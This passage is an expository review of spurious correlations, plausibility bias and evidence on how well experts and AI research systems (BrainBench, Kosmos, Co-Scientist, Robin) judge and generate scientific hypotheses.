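Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, where "random" means roughly that no computer program can compress the data. Almost all long strings are random in this sense. For example, fewer than one in 10⁸² strings of 2,048 binary digits can be compressed by 13.6% or more. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations are spurious.

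The theorems guarantee that some pattern of a general kind exists, but not that a particular gene will correlate with a particular disease. The databases may need to be enormous, since the proven upper limits on the required size grow extremely fast. Above all, the calculation counts every possible string of digits equally, while measurements of real cells or patients have a great deal of structure, so it can't show how often links found in real data are spurious, or that any given link is. Calude and Longo accept that data mining has often been useful, and object only to using it in place of theory and experiment.

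Adding variables to a dataset creates more opportunities for chance correlations, while adding observations of the same variables makes those correlations weaker. If a study of 20 patients includes 40,000 comparisons between unrelated variables, the strongest correlation will typically be about 0.8. With 2,000 patients, it will be about 0.1.

### Signals that many variables share

Adding more patients does not help when a pattern is real but has little to do with the proposed link. Cancer researchers have often argued that a biological mechanism matters in patients because its gene signature, a set of genes whose activity serves as a marker for the mechanism, predicts survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on data from 295 patients and found that three signatures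 with no apparent connection to cancer all significantly predicted survival. The signatures reflected the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice, and where in the body a skin cell came from.

The researchers then made signatures from randomly chosen genes, one to match the size of each of 1,890 gene sets from a public database. Of these random signatures, 77% predicted survival with a p-value below 0.05, and 30% with a p-value below 0.00001. Of 47 published breast cancer signatures, 28 were not significantly better predictors than random signatures of the same size, and 11 were worse than the median random signature.

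Most of this predictive power came from cell division. Venet and colleagues measured cell division with an index of the genes whose activity most closely follows that of PCNA, a protein involved in copying DNA. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with the index. Adjusting for it removed almost all the predictive power of both the published and the random signatures. Deleting known cell-division genes from a signature did not have this effect, because the activity of so many other genes rises and falls with theirs.

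Multiple-testing corrections can't remove such links, because the correlations are not due to chance. Of the individual genes, 26% predicted survival with a p-value below 0.05, and 17% still did so after a false discovery rate correction. The useful comparison is with a null model, a simulation or reshuffling that shows what results would look like if the proposed link did not exist. Here the random signatures served as the null model, and a p-value of 0.00001 was not unusual among them.

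*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which presented another signature, objected that the three unrelated signatures predicted survival only weakly and that Venet and colleagues had tested them on just one group of patients. It argued that a random signature that works in one group will fail in others. That is true of a chance pattern, but a shared signal will appear again wherever the same biology operates. In a second group of 380 patients, 52% of the 1,890 gene sets from the database still predicted survival.

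However, breast cancer may be an extreme case. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* compared its signature with more than five million random ones. Only 1,138 of the random signatures predicted outcome in all three of the first groups of patients, and none did so in a fourth group after correction. A reviewer therefore can't apply the 77% from breast cancer to another disease, and needs a null model for the data in question.

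### An explanation for almost any result

The case for a link often combines statistical support with a rationale, and people can write a good rationale even for a result that is certainly false.

Biologists look for genes that natural selection has recently favoured by scanning genomes for unusual patterns of variation. They then look up what the genes do, and if the answers make sense, they often take this as a sign that the scan worked. Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues tested this habit in *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling* (2012) by simulating 100 datasets of fruit fly chromosomes that had evolved without any selection. In each dataset, they flagged the 0.5% of positions that looked most like the result of selection and noted which real genes lie there. This gave an average of 43 genes per dataset, all of them false positives.

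In 77 of the 100 datasets, some biological category, such as cell adhesion, was significantly overrepresented among the false positives. The datasets averaged about five such categories each, and one had 25. A scan of real fruit fly DNA gave nine, so the number of categories could not distinguish real data from simulations without selection. The researchers had corrected for multiple tests with a method stricter than the false discovery rate correction but less strict than Bonferroni.

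They then took the three genes with the strongest false signals in the first dataset and searched the literature for reasons why selection might have favoured them as flies spread from Africa to Europe. One gene becomes less active during starvation and responds to light, so it might have helped flies adapt to European habitats and day lengths. Another takes part in immune responses, which a new environment could have made more important. For the third they found no direct support, only an indirect chain of the kind that literature-based discovery relies on: its protein interacts with those of two genes that other studies had connected with recent selection.

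All three stories draw on real findings, but they explain selection that never happened. The researchers could write them because most genes do something important and the literature is large enough to suggest a role for almost any gene. They wrote the stories to make a point, so the exercise doesn't measure how often biologists tell such stories by mistake or how often readers believe them.

Language models have made this kind of writing almost effortless. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, started with 31,460 measures built from companies' accounts and looked for ones that predicted stock returns. Only 96 passed a series of increasingly strict tests. They then had a language model write three complete papers about each one, with a different theoretical explanation every time. Another model supplied the names, such as "Operating Liquidity Margin" for the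 ratio of current assets to a measure of earnings. Finding and testing the 96 predictors took about a day of computing, and writing the 288 papers took minutes. Some of the papers cited literature that doesn't exist.

This has been called the industrialization of HARKing, or hypothesizing after the results are known. HARKing is not always bad, since scientists have often noticed a pattern first and explained it later. But the pattern then can't count as a successful prediction, and a reader who sees only the finished paper can't tell whether the pattern or the explanation came first.

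The published version of the work used 95 predictors and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.1, to produce 380 papers in roughly 12 hours, according to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. The instructions in the project's code repository, by Novy-Marx and Velikov, prescribed a type of theory for three of the four papers on each predictor. For example, one paper had to explain the returns by the slow spread of information among investors, and another had to use a theory based on consumption. The model therefore produced a case for each from the same data, although the two theories can have opposite implications. If investors are slow to react, the extra return is a pricing mistake that should shrink as traders notice it, whereas in a consumption-based theory it is usually a reward for bearing risk and should last.

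The 96 predictors may well be genuine, because they had passed demanding tests. One test adjusted for six factors that researchers already use to explain returns, such as company size, and cut the number of predictors from 640 to 183. Many of the eliminated predictors had probably reflected a shared signal, much as the breast cancer signatures reflected cell division. The experiment casts doubt on the value of the theory in each paper, because the model could supply another one on request.

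### How much plausibility is worth

As Pavlidis and colleagues point out, a good story counts as evidence only if such stories are easier to find for true links than for spurious ones. Suppose a scan that detected real selection would produce a sensible category 95% of the time. The simulations without selection produced one 77% of the time. The ratio is about 1.2, so finding a sensible category would raise the probability that the scan had detected real selection from 50% to only about 55%.

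Finance offers a more direct measurement, because researchers can check published explanations against later returns. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) compared about 200 published predictors with others mined from 29,000 accounting ratios without any theory. They scaled both groups to have the same average return during the original study periods. Afterwards, the published predictors kept 53% of that return and the mined ones 51%. Published predictors with risk-based explanations did no better than their mined equivalents, and possibly worse.

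In this setting, peer review and theory added almost nothing to the statistical evidence. The comparison may understate their value, because investors trade on published findings and so reduce the remaining returns. It also covers only one field and research published between 1973 and 2016. The mined predictors also kept half their returns, so the comparison doesn't suggest that searching without theory produces mostly spurious links.

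Plausible hypotheses misled researchers in psychiatric genetics. From the 1990s, they looked for the causes of depression in genes they had good reason to suspect. The best known is the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants block. The review *Major Depressive Disorder* counts more than 1,500 studies of over 200 candidate genes, with conflicting results.

In 2019, geneticists registered an analysis plan in advance, then tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They examined 16 specific variants against up to eight measures of depression. Only one variant passed even a lenient threshold, for one measure, and its effect was tiny. They also found no support for the popular idea that some of these variants cause depression only in people who have experienced trauma or hardship. As a group, the 18 genes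 were no more strongly connected to depression than other genes.

Poor measurement can't easily explain this failure. The geneticists' simulations showed that the study would almost certainly have detected effects as large as those reported earlier, even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses. Very small effects remain possible, and one gene, DRD2, did show a connection in one of the two main samples. But choosing genes by biological argument had worked about as well as choosing them at random. Small studies and selective publication then made the connections look confirmed. In an earlier review of studies that looked for gene variants whose effects depend on the environment, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

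True connections can also seem implausible, so a reviewer who rejects every link without a known mechanism will sometimes reject a discovery. In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill listed plausibility among nine considerations that help to distinguish causes from associations. He thought it helpful but said that researchers could not demand it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who had ridiculed the idea that a traveller on an emigrant ship could catch typhus from the vermin on sick passengers, but body lice do spread the disease.

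Prior knowledge still matters because base rates differ so much. The same test result can justify believing a link proposed by a source that is often right, but not a link found by a blind search. This Bayesian argument is sound as long as the estimated base rate comes from a track record and not from how convincing the idea sounds.

Drug development provides such a track record. Some people inherit variants that disable the gene PCSK9, and they have low cholesterol and less heart disease. This suggested that blocking the PCSK9 protein with a drug would have a similar effect, and such drugs do lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues compared drug programmes with and without human genetic evidence connecting the target to the disease. Those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely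 to progress from clinical trials to approval.

The depression research also started from a gene and a disease, but researchers chose those genes by reasoning from what was known about the brain, and similar reasoning could have led them to many other genes. Genetic support for a drug target comes from measurements in large numbers of people, and those measurements could have shown no connection. It also avoids the common error of mistaking an effect of the disease for a cause, because people inherit their variants before they become ill.

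Even genetic support leaves a lot of uncertainty. Only about one in ten drug programmes that enter clinical trials ends in approval, so most of those with genetic support still fail. Companies may also put more money and effort into targets they already believe in, which could explain some of the difference.

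## How well experts separate true from false before a test

Few kinds of evidence have a track record like that of human genetics, so reviewers must often rely on their own judgement. An experimenter could test that judgement by showing experts an unlabelled mix of true and false links from an AI system and counting how many of the false ones they accepted. No study appears to have reported this figure for working scientists.

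A small pilot of TxGNN, a system that proposes existing drugs for diseases with few or no treatments, comes closest to measuring how well experts separate true hypotheses from false ones before a test. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, showed 12 medical experts 16 of the system's proposals and asked whether each drug could potentially treat the disease. Twelve of the proposals were accurate. For some proposals, the experts saw only the prediction and a confidence score. For others, they also saw the chain of genes, diseases and other concepts linking the drug to the disease. Their accuracy was 46% higher with the chains.

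That increase doesn't show that the experts became better at rejecting false links, because three quarters of the links were true. For example, if they had accepted half of the true links and half of the false ones without the chains, they would have been right 50% of the time. If the chains had simply persuaded them to accept 96% of all links, they would have been right 73% of the time, also a 46% increase, but would have accepted almost twice as many false links. This example is hypothetical, but the rise in overall accuracy doesn't rule it out. The pilot also included only 48 judgements of false links, all about the same four drug-disease pairs.

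Other studies provide only part of the evidence needed, because they use either human-written ideas for which the experimenters know the right answer or AI-generated hypotheses whose truth is unknown.

### Choosing between a real result and a false one

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether experts can recognize a study's real result. Its test, BrainBench, uses abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For 200 of these, neuroscientists wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. They might change "decreases" to "increases" or swap the roles of two brain regions. They kept each false version coherent, so a reader would need to know about the brain to spot it.

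The 171 experts in the analysis had an average of ten years' experience in neuroscience. Each saw nine pairs of abstracts, in which one version was real and the other had a false result, and chose the one they thought was real. They were right 63.4% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy was only slightly higher, at 66.2%, on the answers for which they rated their own expertise highest.

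Language models from 2023 and earlier averaged 81.4%. The researchers measured how predictable each version of an abstract was to the model and counted the more predictable one as its choice, rather than asking the model to choose. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, so they must also have used the background and methods. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

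The researchers trained a very small language model from scratch on neuroscience papers, and it scored 63% on this test, about the same as the experts. Familiarity with how neuroscience results usually turn out may be enough to reach that level without a deep understanding of the brain.

The models' success also may not carry over to links that AI systems propose. In BrainBench, people made the false versions by altering real findings, which often made the text more surprising. A language model writes text that is unsurprising by its own measure, whether or not the claim is true, so measuring surprise may be much less useful for finding the spurious links in its output.

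The experts' accuracy rose with their confidence, so they had some sense of when they were right. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers that rises from about 50% accuracy at the lowest confidence to roughly 73% at the highest, although they rounded its slope so heavily that the upper figure is uncertain. If that figure is about right, experts were still wrong about a quarter of the time when they were most confident.

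### From a choice to an acceptance rate

The BrainBench experts knew that exactly one of the two versions was real, whereas a reviewer usually sees one link at a time and has to accept or reject it. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It can also be used to estimate performance on one of these tasks from performance on the other.

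The simplest version assumes that each link makes an impression of some strength on the reviewer. True links make a stronger impression on average than spurious ones, but the two groups overlap. Within each group, the strengths follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same spread. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d*′. A reviewer with a *d*′ of 0 can't tell true links from spurious ones at all.

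Someone who has to choose between a true and a false item picks the one that makes the stronger impression. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so:

probability of a correct choice = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The experts' 63.4% corresponds to a *d*′ of about 0.48.

A reviewer who sees one link at a time accepts it if their impression of it is stronger than some threshold. To accept 80% of true links, the reviewer must set the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the average impression for true links. The average for spurious links is only 0.48 standard deviations below the average for true ones, so the threshold is 0.36 below the spurious average. The reviewer therefore also accepts about 64% of spurious links.

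The table shows the same calculation for other scores. The last column gives the positive predictive value if 5% of the candidate links are true.

| Correct choices between two options | *d*′ | Spurious links accepted | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 80% | 5% |
| 63.4% (BrainBench experts) | 0.48 | 64% | 6% |
| 66.2% (answers with the highest self-rated expertise) | 0.59 | 60% | 7% |
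| 81.4% (language models) | 1.26 | 34% | 11% |
| 83.3% (the imaginary reviewer from the first section) | 1.37 | 30% | 12% |

By this calculation, matching even the imaginary reviewer's performance would take far more skill than the neuroscientists showed. Given 1,000 links of which 50 were true, a reviewer with the neuroscientists' sensitivity would accept 40 true links and about 608 spurious ones. About 6% of the accepted links would be true, hardly better than the 5% expected from a random selection.

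With the same sensitivity, a stricter reviewer who accepted only 20% of true links would accept about 9% of spurious ones. The list's positive predictive value would rise from 6% to 10%, but the reviewer would reject 40 of the 50 true links.

These figures only illustrate what the BrainBench score would mean under a simple model, and the real false acceptance rate could be higher. The two versions of an abstract share most of their text, so an expert who finds the topic or the methods convincing will have a better impression of both. That shared impression cancels out when the expert chooses between the versions, but it still affects a reviewer's decision about a single link. If half of the variation in impressions were shared, the experts' *d*′ would be 0.34 instead of 0.48, and a reviewer would accept 69% of spurious links. AI systems also often discard their least convincing proposals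 before anyone sees them, which could make the remaining spurious links harder to recognize.

But the real rate could also be lower. Luo and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using outside sources, whereas a reviewer can search the literature, examine the data or ask a colleague. Some spurious links may also contain errors that are much easier to spot than a reversed result. BrainBench also treats the published result as correct, so if some published results were wrong, a few of the experts' apparent mistakes may have been good judgement.

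### Choosing between two promising ideas

The false results in BrainBench were written for the test, whereas reviewers more often have to judge ideas that somebody sincerely believed would work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement by asking experts which of two methods from AI research had performed better. The experts read a description of each method without any results. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared both methods on at least three benchmarks.

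The researchers recruited 25 specialists in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs in total. The experts spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority of the five experts on a topic was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the rate expected from guessing. If each expert had been right 63.4% of the time, as in BrainBench, and their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have been right about 74% of the time. These experts must therefore have been less accurate, or tended to make the same mistakes, or both.

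The experts also did not agree with each other much. An individual expert's answer matched the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would match it about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60% for the best expert on each topic, but they identified the best experts from their answers to the same pairs. If five people all guessed on about nine pairs, the top scorer would get about 69% right on average. The 60% is therefore no evidence that some of the experts could reliably pick the better idea.

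The result may understate experts' accuracy. The researchers describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. With so few pairs, the experts' underlying accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. Both ideas in each pair also came from published research, so reviewers might do better with a list that included some obviously bad ideas.

The experts' mistakes showed a preference for mathematical complexity. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse, and found that people often chose it anyway. This is a form of plausibility bias, because the mathematics made the idea look better without improving its performance. But the same preference would have helped on pairs in which the complex idea won, so the selected pairs can't show how it affected people's accuracy overall.

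The researchers' system, a version of GPT-4.1 with access to earlier papers, was right on 29 of the 45 pairs, or 64.4%. That is only seven more than the experts, but on a larger test of 1,585 pairs it was right 77% of the time. Its advantage came from training on 6,000 earlier pairs and their outcomes. Without that training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time, even when it could search the literature. This suggests that to learn which ideas work, a forecaster needs to make many predictions and see how they turned out, as well as read about the field. Researchers seldom get that much feedback, because testing a single idea can take months.

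### Knowing which outcomes are predictable

Experts may be much better at recognizing which questions they can answer. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question described the set-up and measurements, then asked for the result as a multiple-choice answer, a number or an explanation. Human experts were right about 20% of the time, and 15 language models scored between 14% and 26%. Many questions had far more than two possible answers, so a score of 20% isn't necessarily worse than chance and can't be converted into a false acceptance rate.

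The experts also rated how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered highly predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of how predictable they rated an outcome. The comparison included leading models from late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so newer ones may do better.

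This is the most encouraging evidence for expert judgement, but it applies to a minority of questions. If experts were right 80% of the time on the most predictable outcomes and at least 5% of the time on the rest, their average of 20% means that at most a fifth of their answers were about the most predictable outcomes. For most of the experiments, then, the experts didn't know the outcome and were aware that they didn't.

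A reviewer who says that only an experiment could settle a question is therefore giving useful information, which a form with only "accept" and "reject" options would not record. But the questions in SciPredict did not come with an argument for a particular answer. An AI system's rationale might make an outcome seem more predictable than it is, and so make reviewers' judgments of predictability less reliable.

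### What scientists value in AI hypotheses

The largest study of how scientists judge AI-generated hypotheses is the survey by Bao and colleagues. They started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted the background and main puzzle from each one, leaving out the scientists' own hypotheses. For example, one puzzle is why borrowers repay small loans more reliably when all members of a group are responsible for repayment than when they borrow individually. The scientists' hypothesis is that group members monitor and pressure each other.

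The researchers gave the background and puzzle to 26 language models and asked for new hypotheses. They sent each preprint's author five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. The authors had to pass a short test on the rating criteria before rating them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

About 6% of the scientists invited took part. They resembled those who didn't in seniority, productivity and previous use of AI in research, but they may have been more interested in AI hypotheses or had stronger opinions about them.

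For the probability ratings, Bao and colleagues told the scientists to judge "how believable the hypotheses sound" and added that a probable hypothesis should be intuitive, which is close to a definition of plausibility. The weight that scientists gave this rating when deciding which ideas to adopt therefore shows how strongly plausibility influences them. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we can't tell whether the plausible ones were more often true, or how many false ones the scientists would have accepted.

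The same problem affects the higher probability ratings that scientists gave to ideas like their own. The researchers measured how similar two hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. When an AI hypothesis scored 0.2 higher in similarity to the scientist's own, its probability rating was about 0.7 points higher on a nine-point scale. When scientists rated two hypotheses equally on probability, novelty and feasibility, they still preferred the one more similar to their own. This additional preference was equivalent to about 0.8 points of rated probability.

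This could be bias or good judgement. The scientists had already studied the puzzle, and many had presumably found support for their own hypotheses, so an AI hypothesis that resembles a supported one may well be more likely to be true. To tell bias from good judgement, researchers would need to include false hypotheses that resemble a scientist's own.

Senior scientists, as measured by citations, were less willing to adopt AI hypotheses, but they did not rate them as less probable, novel or feasible. In signal detection terms, they seem to have formed the same impression of the hypotheses but set a higher threshold for adopting them. They would then accept fewer spurious links, but also fewer true ones. The survey can't show whether they are any better at telling the two apart.

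Scientists also rarely get to judge a null hypothesis, which proposes that two things are unrelated, because models seldom write one. Bao and colleagues used a trained classifier to count null hypotheses and found that humans seldom proposed them, but that all the models, including two that could search the web, did so even less often. The classifier learned from examples written by a language model, so its 99.5% accuracy on such examples may not hold for real papers, but the difference between humans and models was consistent.

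A reviewer reading a list of AI hypotheses therefore sees many reasons for each possible connection and almost none against it. In BrainBench, the experts could compare each false result with the real one, but someone vetting a single link has to imagine the alternative, and the system that proposed the link is unlikely to provide it.

Language models predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same instructions as the scientists, and the correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' did not exceed 0.35 on any criterion. The models gave most hypotheses similar, fairly good scores. Asking them to use the extremes of the scale made little difference.

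A model that disagrees with scientists could be a better or worse judge of truth than they are, and only tests of the hypotheses could settle which. In BrainBench, models were right more often than experts, although the two groups mostly found different abstracts difficult (the correlation in difficulty was only 0.15).

A model that agrees with scientists may still be bad at judging which hypotheses are true. Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the ratings themselves. Given two biology hypotheses, it correctly predicted 67% of the time which one a scientist would consider more probable. For comparison, two reviewers who score the same pair of conference papers agree on which is better about 61% of the time. Such a model could save reviewers time, but it has learned what scientists find believable. If a system used it to select hypotheses, reviewers would see more links that appeal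 to them, whether or not more of those links were true.

### How consistent a reviewer's judgement is

A reviewer may not give the same answer twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh, a human idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field, was the same in both rounds, but the researchers did not know in advance that an idea would be repeated.

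The ratings of the repeated idea were moderately consistent, with a reliability of about 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. On a ten-point scale of overall quality, a researcher's rating had to change by about 4.4 points before Zhang and colleagues could be confident that the person's opinion had changed. With this much random variation, a researcher who considers one idea a full point better than another would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time when rating each once.

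The evidence that ratings generally shifted in one direction is weak, despite the word "drift" in the paper's title. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which was not statistically significant. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities also stayed about the same. The study therefore mainly shows that individual ratings are noisy. This noise is easier to deal with than a shared preference for complex or familiar ideas, because averaging several independent ratings reduces it.

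Noisy ratings can also make an AI system appear to improve. After the first round, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an automated evaluator to match the researchers' ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. The average rating of the AI ideas rose by 0.29 points, but the rating of the repeated idea, which had not changed, rose by more. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea left a difference of −0.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The study provides no evidence that the adjustment produced better ideas, but it can't rule out a modest improvement.

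## How selected AI hypotheses have fared when tested

Researchers have tested several groups of AI proposals that people had judged promising. To interpret the results, we need to know how many ideas each system generated, who selected among them, and how many the researchers tested.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

The most informative study compared reviewers' opinions of the same ideas before and after someone carried them out. It built on a 2024 study in which Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford collected ideas from 49 specialists in natural language processing and from a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of seven topics, the system wrote about 4,000 rough ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked these to choose its best. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human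 ones.

For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning its origin. They could adjust details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 new reviewers, who also didn't know the ideas' origins, scored the papers and code.

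The table shows the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly further on every measure, but the study does not establish that the AI ideas were worse in the end. The final differences were not significant when Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each project. Most were significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

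Luck in the initial scores is unlikely to explain the result here. Exceptionally high scores often fall when measured again because they were partly luck, but the researchers assigned ideas at random instead of picking those with the best reviews. The quality of the work doesn't seem to explain the result either, since reviewers found the projects in both groups about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. The people with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours on average compared with 113, which may have had some effect.

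The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed that a method would work and judged how interesting it would be if it did. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Such a rating measures the value of success and is weak evidence of its probability. However, the reviewers also rated how effective they expected each method to be, and for the AI ideas this score fell by almost two points after the experiments. They had ignored the probability of success in some judgements and overestimated it in others.

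Carrying out the ideas also exposed weaknesses that were hard to see in a proposal, such as high computing costs or a missing comparison with earlier methods. Some AI ideas had appealed to reviewers partly because they included experiments that were too expensive to run. One proposed that native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, and a reviewer of the proposal thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished work criticized the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Removing those six from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

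The early scores also poorly predicted which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between scores before and after the experiments was mostly weak, and for excitement about AI ideas it was moderately negative. Choosing the AI ideas rated most exciting might have produced worse results than choosing at random, although 24 ideas are too few to be confident about this.

All of the ideas concerned prompting language models. The system used a model from 2024, so today's systems may do better. The averages also don't show that some projects succeeded. Several participants developed their projects into papers and submitted them for publication.

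### Which of Kosmos's statements were accurate

A research idea can score poorly for many reasons, so a low score doesn't show which part of the reasoning went wrong. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) checked individual statements in reports written by the AI system of the same name. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective. Over up to 12 hours, the system analyses the data, searches the literature and writes three or four reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

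The developers took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They then marked it as supported or refuted. Mitchener and colleagues give the results as percentages, which fit only one set of whole numbers:

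| Basis of the statement | Statements checked | Accurate | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Synthesis statements interpret the data in light of published findings, so they are the most likely to contain new connections. For someone using Kosmos to find candidate links, the 57.9% is therefore more relevant than the overall figure. The overall figure is higher mainly because four fifths of the statements were of the other two kinds.

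Because there were only 19 synthesis statements, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The difference in accuracy between them and the other statements is probably real, since chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the statements are independent, and statements from the same report may share a mistake.

Synthesis is probably weaker because errors accumulate. If a synthesis statement depends on one result from the data and one from the literature, each is accurate as often as the table shows, and their errors are independent, both will be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The other 30% or so of synthesis statements would have a faulty premise even if Kosmos combined results without mistakes. Kosmos would also have to draw the wrong conclusion from about one in six pairs of correct premises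 for accuracy to fall from 70% to 57.9%.

One of Kosmos's better results shows how that second kind of error can happen. The system analysed chemical measurements from the brains of 17 mice, some of which researchers had cooled to protect the brain from injury. It concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. To rule out the possibility that they were making new ones instead, it checked whether the amounts of the products rose with those of the raw materials, and found no strong relationship. But the data included only the amount of each substance at one moment. A substance can pass quickly through a cell without building up, so the measurements couldn't show which process was supplying the products. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the system's conclusion on this point was not definitive.

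Kosmos's main conclusion matched that of the scientists who had collected the data, and its estimates for the 15 most affected substances were almost identical to theirs. This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos can analyse data correctly, but it is not a second test of the biological claim, because both analyses used the same mice.

The experts' labels have a similar limitation. A statement that fits the literature can still be false, and an entirely new link may have no published evidence for or against it. The 57.9% therefore measures how often Kosmos's interpretations agreed with what experts could find or reproduce. Nobody knows how many of the new links among them would be confirmed by experiments.

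### Drugs that worked in cells

Two of the best-known AI research systems, Co-Scientist and Robin, have had proposals tested in the laboratory. *Nature* published papers on both in May 2026, a year after the first results appeared. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, asked Co-Scientist to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. They narrowed down its predictions using computational analysis and feedback from clinicians, then tested the remaining drugs. Some inhibited several leukaemia cell lines at concentrations that a patient could realistically receive.

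The realistic concentrations matter because many drugs will kill cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. If the clinicians removed many poor candidates, the results reflect their work as well as Co-Scientist's, and a user without such help could expect more failures. The paper's abstract reports that some candidates worked but not how many the researchers tested, so readers can't work out a success rate from the abstract alone.

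A second test involved liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and researchers tested three drugs against those targets on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in the laboratory. They also tested two drugs chosen by Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher who co-wrote the paper. Two of the system's three drugs reduced the signs of scarring, and neither of Peltz's did.

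This is one of the few direct comparisons between a system's choices and an expert's, but it involved only five drugs and one expert. Two of the five drugs worked, and both were among the three the system chose. If the system and Peltz had been equally good at choosing, this would have happened 30% of the time. The result is encouraging for Co-Scientist but provides little evidence that it chooses better than Peltz, let alone experts in general.

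Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, also disputed how new the idea was, objecting that the drugs the system proposed were already well known to reduce scarring. If so, these candidates had a high chance of success before they were tested. Finding well-supported candidates in a large literature is still useful, but their success is a poor guide to how often the system's more original proposals would work.

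Robin, an AI system from the non-profit FutureHouse, worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Cells at the back of the eye normally engulf and digest debris from the light-sensing cells, but they do this less well in people with the disease. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would make the cells engulf more debris. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. In the first round, a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK made the cells engulf more. Robin then proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor already prescribed for glaucoma in Japan, and it also worked in the cells.

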